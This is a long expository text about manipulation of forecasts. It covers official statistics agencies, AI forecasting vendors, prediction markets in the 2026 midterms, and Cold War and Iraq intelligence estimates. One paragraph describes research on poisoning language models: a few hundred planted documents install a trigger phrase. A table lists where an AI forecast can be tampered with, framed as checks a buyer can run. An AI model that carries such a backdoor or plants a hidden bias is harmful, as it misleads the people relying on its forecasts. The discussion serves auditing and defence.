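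Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems found in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2022) that over-optimism is harmful, though it might seem useful if it encourages investment. They could not just compare countries with high and low forecasts, because a country may have a high forecast for good reasons. Instead they used the IMF's practice of moving its mission chiefs, the officials who lead its work on a country, from one country to another. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, so the arrival of an optimist raises a country's forecast for a reason unrelated to its economy, creating a natural experiment that can reveal a response function.

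Countries with over-optimistic forecasts were more likely to suffer recessions, budget problems and difficulty paying for imports in later years, probably because governments, firms and households borrowed more against income they never received. This explanation assumes that a mission chief's optimism affects the country only through the forecast. An optimistic chief may also recommend looser policies, in which case the forecast would be only part of the cause.

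### How well the protections work

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The ten principles require statistics offices to choose methods on professional grounds, publish impartially and keep individual answers confidential. There is no penalty for breaking them, and they did not prevent Argentina's government from taking over INDEC, its statistics office, nearly 13 years after their adoption. They are useful mainly as a standard that a statistician can cite when refusing an instruction.

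International bodies with money or legal powers have done somewhat better, though slowly. The IMF requires its members to supply accurate data, and in 2013 it formally censured Argentina, its first censure of any member. It lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government replaced the index. Since 2011 the European Union has been able to fine eurozone countries up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting their deficits or debts. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018. Both cases concerned regional governments' accounts, so nobody has yet tested the fines against a finance minister who falsified national figures.

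A fixed release calendar removes the choice of when to publish. It costs almost nothing, and everyone can see any delay. The American jobs report of August 2026 came out on schedule, with large downward revisions, on the day the Senate voted on the new commissioner. A calendar cannot help if the office has no data to publish, as in October 2025.

The evidence for limiting early access to official statistics is unusually good. Until the national statistician ended the practice in July 2017, British ministers and officials could see many statistics 24 hours before publication, and some access lists had more than a hundred names. The pound often began to move in the right direction before the figures came out. Research by Alexander Kurov and co-authors found that this early movement largely disappeared after the change. Without the change, outsiders could not have known whether traders had early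 information or were simply good at forecasting.

The American president still receives the jobs figures the evening before their release. In January 2026 Trump posted a chart that included unpublished figures from the next morning's report, and the White House called the disclosure inadvertent. Short access lists limit how many people can cause a leak or profit from one, but they do not prevent publishing errors such as the early release of Britain's 2025 budget forecast.

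Rules on appointment and dismissal matter most when the figures are bad for the government. An American commissioner has a four-year term, but the president can end it at any time, so the term does not protect the commissioner from the person most likely to object to the figures. British MPs can veto the dismissal of the OBR's leaders, which is a much stronger safeguard. Legal independence can also fall short, as ELSTAT's did not protect Georgiou from the courts. His successors know that a correct figure can lead to 15 years of litigation, even if the Supreme Court eventually clears the statistician. A statistics law should therefore also protect officials from prosecution for professional decisions made in good faith, and leave disputes about method to other statisticians.

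Canada reformed its statistics law in 2017, after a second chief statistician resigned over the office's independence. The chief statistician now has a fixed five-year term, which the government can end early only for cause. A minister can still overrule the office on how it carries out its statistical programmes, but must give reasons in a published order. American courts might not let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss a commissioner, but Congress could still require any instruction about a statistic to be written and published.

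## Checking AI forecasts and prediction markets for manipulation

A statistics office usually has a named head, a published calendar and a law that limits what ministers can do to it. A company that sells AI forecasts rarely has any of these, and anyone with an account can move a price on a prediction market. Because many AI forecasters rely on market prices, placing a bet may also be the easiest way to shift an AI forecast.

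### Six places where someone can move an AI forecast

| Place | Who controls it | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's developer, and anyone whose writing ends up in the data | Run the same open questions the day before and the day after each model update |
| Web sources | Website owners, the search engine, and the vendor that filters the results | Rerun the forecast without the most-used sources |
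| Instructions and research procedure | The vendor, and sometimes the buyer's own staff | Read the instructions and keep a dated copy of every version |
| Combining rule | The vendor | Ask for the separate estimates and recompute the final number |
| Question wording | Whoever types the question | Ask the opposite question too, and log every question, including discarded ones |
| Display | Whoever designs the screen or report | Compare the screen with the raw output |

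Buyers can do least about tampering with training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Making a model slightly too hopeful about one party would be a subtler attack, and nobody has shown it in a commercial forecaster. A more likely problem is that the developer updates the model for some other reason and the forecasts shift. A buyer who keeps fifty unresolved questions and reruns them before and after each update will notice if, say, every forecast about energy prices moves by several points on a day without news.

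Outsiders can reach the web sources more easily. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots different questions and found that they repeated the network's false claims in only 5 per cent of answers. These chatbots mostly cited the network on topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Neither test involved forecasts, but they suggest that forecasts on obscure questions, such as who will win a county election or whether a small country's minister will resign, are the most exposed to manipulation.

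The cold forecast that Alexander bought cited 212 sources, more than most customers will read. A buyer can instead group the sources by owner and rerun the forecast without each group in turn. AI forecasters give slightly different answers each time, so the buyer also needs to measure how much identical runs vary. If their standard deviation is four points, the standard error of the difference between ten runs with a group and ten without it is 4 × √(2/10), or about 1.8 points, so a shift of five points is unlikely to be chance. At the $8 that Alexander paid, the twenty runs would cost $160.

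*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, and most made almost no difference to accuracy. Telling a model to consider how often similar events had happened helped slightly. Telling it to reason in a Bayesian way, revising a starting probability as evidence came in, reduced accuracy. These are average effects over many questions, so they don't rule out a prompt that shifts the forecast on a single question, which is all that someone who wants a particular answer needs.

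The rule for combining estimates can change a forecast without any new evidence. Many vendors push the average of several estimates away from 50 per cent, because these averages tend to be too cautious. A typical rule multiplies the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a constant. With a constant of 1.7, an average of 60 per cent becomes 67 and an average of 70 becomes 81. This may well improve accuracy, but if a ministry acts when a forecast reaches 75 per cent, whoever chooses the constant can decide whether an average of 70 triggers action.

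Buyers can check whether a forecast depends on the question's wording by also asking the opposite question. If a system gives a 60 per cent chance that a bill will pass this year and a 50 per cent chance that it won't, a trader could sell both bets at those prices, collect 110 cents and pay out exactly 100 whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) uses this guaranteed profit to measure how badly a forecaster contradicts itself, and finds that forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate. The check doesn't require knowing the outcome, so a buyer can run it today on a forecast about 2040.

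### How far AI forecasters copy market prices

When plain models were shown the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, the gap between their score and the market's shrank by about 85 per cent. Using the price is often sensible. *AIA Forecaster* (Rohan Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. On questions from heavily traded markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The danger of manipulation is greater when a system gives the same weight to the price in a market with eleven traders.

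A buyer of an AI forecasting system can measure how much weight it gives to a market price by supplying a false one. Suppose the real price is 40 per cent and the system's forecasts average 43. The buyer changes only the price, to 60, and the forecasts now average 55. They have moved 12 points in response to a 20-point change, so the system's weight on the price is 0.6. Anyone who moves the real price by five points will move the forecast by about three. An official therefore learns very little from finding that the AI forecast agrees with the market.

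### Vendors that trade on their own forecasts

At a forecasting conference in 2026, the founder of Preseen, a start-up, told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Another company, FutureSearch, says it beats the stock market by 25 per cent with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general rises and falls in share prices. Alexander believes both companies, which is reasonable given how well AI forecasters now do in open contests.

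A customer should still ask for the account statements. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, though Alexander elsewhere gives the company's claim as a factor of 100,000. At a steady rate, the money would have grown almost fivefold every month, and about four fifths of the profit would have come in the last month. The total would then reflect a few recent weeks more than the whole seven months. It would also be a poor guide to whether the AI could make another $2 million, because large orders push the price against the buyer. Successes are also more likely to be reported, since founders whose AI lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference.

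A vendor that trades on its forecasts has a reason to be accurate if it holds its bets until the event is settled, because it loses money when it is wrong. If it sells soon after publishing, it profits from its customers' reaction whether or not the forecast is right. For example, a vendor that believes an event has a 45 per cent chance could buy 100,000 contracts at 45 cents and then publish a forecast of 55 per cent. If customers push the price up to 50 cents, the vendor can sell for a profit of $5,000. Inflating the forecast by ten points would barely affect its Brier score.

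American courts dealt with publishers who profit from their own recommendations long before AI. Capital Gains Research Bureau, a newsletter publisher, bought shares, recommended them to its readers as long-term investments, and sold when the price rose. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the regulator could force it to disclose the practice. But in 1985 the Court held that the law on investment advisers does not cover publishers who send the same general advice to all their subscribers. A company that publishes identical AI forecasts to everyone could argue that this law does not cover it either, though general bans on fraud would still apply.

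Customers' contracts should require the vendor to say who receives the forecast first and whether the vendor, its staff or any related fund trades on the subjects it forecasts. When the vendor delivers its answer, it should also have to disclose any position it holds on the customer's question and promise not to sell that position for a fixed period.

A vendor also learns from the questions its customers ask. A company that asks how likely a regulator is to block its merger with a rival reveals that it is considering one. Customers should insist that the vendor neither trade on their questions nor pass them to anyone who does, especially if the customer is a ministry asking how markets would react to a devaluation.

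### How a trade moves a price

A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 41 cents as a 41 per cent chance. But the price is only what somebody recently paid. Suppose a contract on a quiet congressional race last traded at 41 cents, and the only offers to sell are 200 contracts at 42 cents, 300 at 44 and 100 at 47. Someone who buys all 600 pays $263 and raises the last traded price to 47 cents.

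If the candidate's real chance is 41 per cent, the contracts are worth $246 on average. The buyer risks $263, but the expected cost of moving the price by six points is only $17.

On some sites, traders buy from a program instead of from other traders. One example is Manifold, where users compete mainly for reputation and can donate winnings to charity. Its program holds a pool of y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, and the price of "yes" is n/(n + y). When a trader spends x on "yes", the program adds x contracts of each kind to the pool, then gives the trader enough "yes" contracts that the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts left in the pool again multiply to y × n.

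When a market's pool holds 1,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" contracts, the price is 50 per cent. A trader who spends 106 receives 201 "yes" contracts, which leaves about 905 "yes" and 1,106 "no" contracts in the pool and raises the price to 55 per cent. The same move would cost ten times as much in a pool with 10,000 of each, but the trader would still need no evidence about the event.

### Whether other traders correct the price

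Many economists have argued that manipulation fades almost at once because other traders bet against it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by five points with a bet, lower it by five points with a bet, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

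The effects were still visible after 60 days, although other traders had reversed part of the change, quickly in the first week and then more slowly. The reversal was stronger in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those where another platform listed the same question. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

One explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who would have said 50 per cent sees 55 and supposes that others know something. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a five-point change is small enough to look plausible, while a very large one might persuade fewer people. In an earlier experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. He found that the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Racing bettors probably agree more closely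 than prediction-market traders on what the odds should be. Manifold had only about 10,000 active users during the main experiment, so the results are a better guide to small markets than to markets on a presidential race.

A rich trader can sometimes keep a price high even in a large market. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, studied every trade on the exchange Intrade in the last two weeks of the 2012 American presidential campaign. One trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost close to $4 million. The trader's large standing orders stopped Romney's price from falling, and his chances looked several points better on Intrade than on the rival exchange Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi could not establish the motive. The trader may have been trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier, protecting another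 investment, or betting on a win they expected.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump in 2024, temporarily raising Trump's odds on Polymarket. The trader won more than $80 million. A huge one-sided bet is not proof of manipulation, because until the votes came in, outsiders had no sure way to tell an informed trader like this one from the trader who lost on Romney. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million, according to the same paper.

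Defenders of prediction markets argue, with good reason in the case of large markets, that anyone who pushes a price away from the true probability gives other traders a chance to profit. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulators can even make prices more accurate on average, because the money they are willing to lose gives other people a reason to research the question.

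The argument is much weaker for small markets because other traders can win only what the manipulator loses. In the congressional race above, that is $17 on average. To win it, a trader would have to find the market, estimate the odds more accurately than the price, and leave money on the exchange until the election. Few people therefore have a reason to correct manipulation that costs so little.

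### What a few hundred dollars can do

In 2026, reports spread that very small sums could distort the odds on the American midterm elections. The popular version was that a few hundred dollars can change who appears to be ahead, and the investigation closest to it is the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* (Yoon, 2026) cites research that a $3,500 bet could move the price by at least five cents in 97 per cent of midterm markets.

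The Collective, a non-profit research group, examined 7,466 markets on that year's House and Senate races, using data up to 10 August. It used the unfilled orders to calculate how far a new bet would move each price. In 69 per cent of the markets with less than $10,000 of trading, a $100 bet would have moved the price by five cents or more. On Polymarket, the top 1 per cent of wallets accounted for 68 per cent of the money traded, and ten wallets had bet on 426 of the 470 races. A wallet is an account on a public ledger, and one person can own several.

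The briefing gives 87 per cent as the share of markets with less than $10,000 of trading, and 80 per cent as the share with either that little trading or more trading but few traders. Both figures can't be right, because the second group includes the first. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), gives 87 per cent for the combined group, so the briefing may have swapped the two figures. Either way, $100 could have moved the price by five cents in more than half of the markets, if those with standing orders were typical.

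The Collective did not measure how often such a bet would change the apparent leader. In a two-candidate race, a five-cent move can change the leader only if the leader is below 55 cents. Close races attract the most money, and 95 per cent of Kalshi's congressional trading was in 50 races. The markets that were cheapest to move were therefore probably mostly in safe seats, where $100 might raise an outsider's apparent chances from 5 to 10 per cent. That could still matter to a donor deciding whether to support the outsider. In a primary with six candidates, the leader may have only 30 per cent, so a small bet could more easily change the order.

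Prices are also easiest to move early in a campaign, when trading is light and prices may matter most. The Collective counted $133 million of trading on congressional races by 10 August. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts the total at $1.87 billion, though it used different data. Most of the money arrived in the last weeks, after donors had chosen whom to support and weak candidates had dropped out. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Collective, calls deliberate price manipulation a possible form of "undeclared and unregulated financial support for a campaign".

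### Changing the news or the result

Someone can also move a price by changing what traders believe. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes a 21-year-old man who released invented election polls under the name of a fake company in August 2026. Many people suspected a plot to move prediction markets, but he said he was running a social experiment to see how fast the figures would spread and was not trying to profit.

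Some people may have altered the source used to settle a bet. Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* describes a Polymarket contract, settled using a published war map, on when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. A staff member allegedly changed the map just before the market closed, which may have earned some traders returns of more than 33,000 per cent. French authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with weather sensors to win $21,398 from a $119 bet. If these allegations are true, both are cases of steering, and the price record would make the people responsible look like skilled forecasters.

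Anyone who relies on a market price should read the contract's settlement rule, because a contract that depends on one sensor, one map or one official's wording is easier to rig than one that depends on certified election results.

### Market odds in the news

Kalshi has agreements with CNN, CNBC and Fox Corporation, and Polymarket has agreements with the newsletter company Substack and with Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*. People who would never open a trading account now see the odds beside the news. CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) urges journalists to be wary of these odds, especially during elections.

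The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* warns that foreign governments could place bets to move a market's price and let news organisations present it as a neutral signal. Good Authority describes a scenario by the political scientist Andrew Hall, in which newspapers report that traders backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund are betting on J. D. Vance to get him favourable coverage on CNN. In the scenario, Republicans reply that the price is justified, and nobody can quickly find out who is right. Hall also thinks manipulation is not easy and may not sway enough voters to decide an election.

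The evidence on voters is thin. Yoon cites a study published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which found that market odds shape voters' views of whether a candidate can win, even though voters distrust the markets. Primary voters often care about a candidate's chances, but changing their view of those chances may not change their votes.

Election officials also worry about what happens after the vote. Jared DeMarinis, who runs Maryland's elections, told Fortune (2026) that betting was "a troubling trend" for administrators across the country. If a candidate priced at 90 per cent loses, some supporters may conclude that the election was stolen, even though one in ten such candidates should lose.

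News organisations could make manipulation more expensive by showing an average price over 24 hours. Holding a price ten points too high for one hour raises that average by only 0.4 points. To move it further, a manipulator has to hold the price all day while other traders bet against it. Broadcasters could also show the amount of money traded and refuse to quote markets where that amount is below a set minimum.

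### How markets and polls did in the 2026 midterms

Traders put $2.7 billion into the 2026 elections on Kalshi and Polymarket, compared with $8.5 billion in 2024, when the presidential race attracted 94 per cent of the money. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026. On the eve of the vote, Kalshi's prices had given them about a 93 per cent chance of winning the House and a 74 per cent chance of winning the Senate, according to Andrew Wilson (2026) in *The House Won, Sort Of*.

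Kalshi and Polymarket each said afterwards that the favourite had won in 98 per cent of races. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because about 270 of the 435 House members won by more than 15 points, and most of those winners were easy to predict. The institute also reports a Reason Foundation analysis that separated Kalshi's races by whether anyone had published a poll, since pollsters tend to choose close races.

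| Kalshi races | Number | Favourite won | Approximate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without polls | 344 | 99% | 3 |
| With polls | 210 | 89% | 23 |
| All | 554 | 95% | 26 |

The 89 per cent is a strong result, but it doesn't show whether the prices were well calibrated, because a favourite at 55 cents counts the same as one at 99. A more informative *Washington Post* analysis of hundreds of 2026 primaries found that candidates priced between 70 and 80 per cent won 75 per cent of the time, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub*.

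Williams (2026) reports in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets picked the winners of several key races better than late polls did. But traders can read the polls and often follow them. Yglesias (2026) observed in September, in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, that market prices were basically in line with the polls and did not seem to add much to them.

Polls and prediction markets have also failed together. Before Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August, every recent poll had Francesca Hong at least 20 points ahead, and her victory seemed certain. David Crowley won, as Talking Points Memo's *'Prediction' Markets Get Trounced in Hong's Defeat* (2026) reported. In November, the markets also failed to predict Annie Andrews's win over the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a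 few surprises* (2026).

Accurate final prices do not rule out earlier manipulation, because by election day the markets were at their deepest and traders had the most information. Kalshi says that its favourites three months before an election have won about nine times out of ten, but this figure also includes easy races. An auditor should score the August prices in competitive races, since donors and candidates could act on those.

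### Rules on election contracts and insider trading

Federal law bars exchanges from listing contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) tried to stop Kalshi from listing election contracts, but Kalshi won in court in 2024. The CFTC also proposed a rule that would have banned such contracts as gaming. Under new leadership in 2025, it dropped its appeal and withdrew the proposal. In June 2026 it proposed a new rule whose definition of gaming leaves out elections, so the ban would not apply to election contracts.

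Over a dozen states have sued over prediction markets, mostly on the ground that they are gambling, and Arizona has brought a criminal case against Kalshi, according to Santa Clara University. The federal regulator, the CFTC, has sided with the exchanges and threatened to sue state regulators. It should have five commissioners, but at the time it had only one, a Trump appointee. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. has connections with both Kalshi and Polymarket.

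Insider trading is a separate problem, because insiders usually make prices more accurate. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 52 per cent of long-shot bets on military events had won. Fairly priced long shots should win much less than half the time, and on Kalshi buyers of contracts under 10 cents have lost more than 60 per cent of their money. The Polymarket win rate suggests that some traders knew military plans, though it does not identify them. American prosecutors have charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on operations in Venezuela. Accurate prices on such bets could warn the people about to be attacked.

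Federal employees may not trade on secret government information, but the law is less clear about a campaign worker who knows that a candidate is about to withdraw. Traders can bet on such withdrawals, as Lang and Price note in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket, which make money from the trading they oversee, fill part of the legal gap with their own rules. Depending on the market, Kalshi bars party leaders, some officials and their staff, employees of polling companies and members of their households. It has taken action over political insider trading in primaries in Minnesota, Texas and Virginia, and banned the former congressman George Santos for life for breaking its rules on market manipulation. Polymarket has looked into "dozens" of election-related cases, according to KSMU's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related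 cases* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check prediction markets for manipulation. Anyone can see trades on Polymarket's international site but not who made them, while Kalshi does not publish trades by customer. For ordinary futures markets, the CFTC publishes a weekly report showing the share of contracts held by the four and eight largest traders, without naming them. Before showing election odds, a broadcaster could use the same kind of report on election contracts to check whether the odds depended on a handful of people.

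## Judging security warnings that cannot be tested in public

Anyone can compare the price of an election bet with the result within weeks, but a warning that a foreign army may attack can go untested for decades. The issuing agency keeps its evidence secret, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Attacks are rare, so there are few outcomes to compare with the warnings. Acting on a correct warning may also deter the attack, which makes the warning look false. Ministers and legislators mostly have to judge these warnings by the issuer's reputation, which gives the issuer unusual influence over budgets and wars.

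### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a country faces a 1 per cent chance of attack each year. Its warning system sounds an alarm before 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet years. Over 1,000 such years, the system would on average warn of 9.5 attacks, miss 0.5 and give 49.5 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with an attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
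| Quiet years | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All years | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms come before an attack, so an alarm means about a 16 per cent chance of attack. A minister who hears that the system catches 95 per cent of attacks may think the chance is 95 per cent. The system is still useful, because an attack is 16 times as likely as usual after an alarm, and the chance falls to about one in 1,900 when there is no alarm. A 16 per cent chance may well justify recalling troops from leave, but few people would think it justifies starting a war.

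A system that never missed an attack would raise the chance that an alarm is correct only from 16 per cent to 17. Cutting false alarms from 5 per cent of quiet years to 1 per cent would instead raise it to 49 per cent. If a second system with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to nearly 80 per cent, provided the two systems made their errors independently. If both relied on the same informant, the second alarm might add almost nothing.

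One country's experience is too short to reveal these error rates. There is an 82 per cent chance of no attack in 20 years, and the system would give about one false alarm in that time. A useless system that sounded at random in 5 per cent of years would have the same record. Preventing attacks also makes the record look worse, because if the government deterred half the attacks it had warning of, only 8 per cent of alarms would be followed by an attack.

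### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would soon have ready to fire. Their forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments in which any agency can record a dissent. The table uses figures from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified documents.

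| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957, joint estimate | Up to 500 |
| Early 1960, Air Force | About 200 |
| Early 1960, joint estimate | 140 to 200 |
| Early 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10 to 25 |

Even the last figure was slightly too high. Analysts could track Soviet missile tests, but they had almost no evidence about production. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing from February 1961 that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too important to leave out. They also reasoned that there could be missile sites they had no evidence of. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. When the bombers did not appear, the Air Force applied the same number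 to missiles.

The Air Force gained most directly from high estimates of Soviet missiles, since they justified more American missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced low estimates. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, took the complaint to the CIA's director in 1958. An intelligence committee investigated and confirmed the CIA's count of six tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also gained, because the high American estimates made it easier to believe his false boast in 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs.

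President Eisenhower resisted the alarm because he had checked the forecasters' record. He asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the predicted bombers had not appeared, and learned that the forecasters had assumed a second factory that the Soviets never built. But Eisenhower could not tell the public about the secret U-2 flights that gave him further reason for doubt. The high estimates leaked to his opponents while much of the contrary evidence stayed classified.

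Satellites largely settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The American build-up probably does not explain why the Soviets had fewer missiles than forecast, because the CIA concluded that they had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and work on better ones.

Estimators then made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet missile forces. In 1964 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's book *Watching the Bear*.

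### The Soviet RYAN programme

In the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, built a computer model to warn of an American surprise attack. It was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest official American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), for which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

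The KGB's model, which began running in 1979, held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. Its designers reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. It scored Soviet power as a percentage of total American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as critical. By 1984 the score was 45. About 200 KGB staff entered the data, and the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, reportedly received results every month.

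Whoever chose the weights had great influence over the score. Suppose economic strength made up a third of the total. An official who marked the Soviet economy down by 15 points would lower the score from 45 to 40, even if American behaviour had not changed.

The KGB had told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model, which made the leaders more dependent on the KGB. The Board suspects that the model appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. In May 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the United States was preparing for war. He expanded RYAN into a worldwide search for signs of an attack and pressed allied services to join it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, officers reported ones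 they did not believe. These reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears.

A forecast of nuclear attack is especially dangerous if its readers believe in striking first, as Soviet military doctrine recommended. In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not respond. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet alert might mean. If they had raised their own alert, KGB officers would have had real signs of preparation to report.

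The Board found no evidence that the Soviets had tied RYAN to their war plans, and could not say how strongly the program influenced the Politburo. Experts still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The Board's review became public only in 2015, after a 12-year effort by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) had already published a 1995 study for the US government in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Soviet fear of a first strike.

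In 1984, two American estimates dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda. The Board thought the analysts should have listed each plausible explanation, how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the alarm was propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that the fear was real. If needlessly toning down an exercise does 1 unit of harm and provoking a frightened nuclear power does 100, the expected harm is 20 from dismissing the fear and 0.8 from taking it seriously. With these figures, caution is better unless the chance of real fear is below about 1 per cent.

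Anyone who assumes that inaction would do enough harm can use this method to justify almost any response. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, argued that the country should not wait for proof of Iraq's nuclear programme, because that proof could be a mushroom cloud. Analysts should therefore report the probability separately and leave elected politicians to weigh the consequences.

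### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The agencies had never produced one on that subject alone, and their last full joint assessment dated from December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks and wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

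After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. In 2004 the committee found that these judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found that assessments made before the estimate had been generally accurate and cautious, especially about nuclear weapons. When a forecast changes abruptly, readers should ask what new evidence justified the change, though the change alone does not prove political pressure.

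The intelligence agencies' estimate of Iraq's weapons gave the Bush administration an official argument for a war it was already promoting. Congress authorised force ten days after the agencies finished the estimate. Jackson, of the website FactCheck.org, reports that only six of the 100 senators had read it in full by one account, and 22 by another. Hillary Clinton and John McCain, who both voted for the war, later admitted they had not read it in full. The shorter public version left out the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme.

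An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, also gained influence by claiming that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American analysts relied on German reports of his interviews. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council. PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report* noted that the CIA's director, George Tenet, sat behind Powell, which seemed to endorse the evidence. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

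The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials, reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. But it said the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Officials who want a war don't have to ask for a particular forecast if analysts know which one they want.

### Rival teams, dissents and written standards

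Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the official estimates were too complacent, and in 1976 the board arranged for outsiders to examine the same secret evidence. The outsiders, who became known as Team B, worked in three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) praised the technical panels, whose members had a useful exchange with the official analysts.

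The panel on objectives did much worse. Its organisers chose members from only one side of the debate, which the committee thought predetermined the result. The agencies sent relatively junior analysts to argue against the panel's eminent members, and one-sided accounts leaked to the press. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker.

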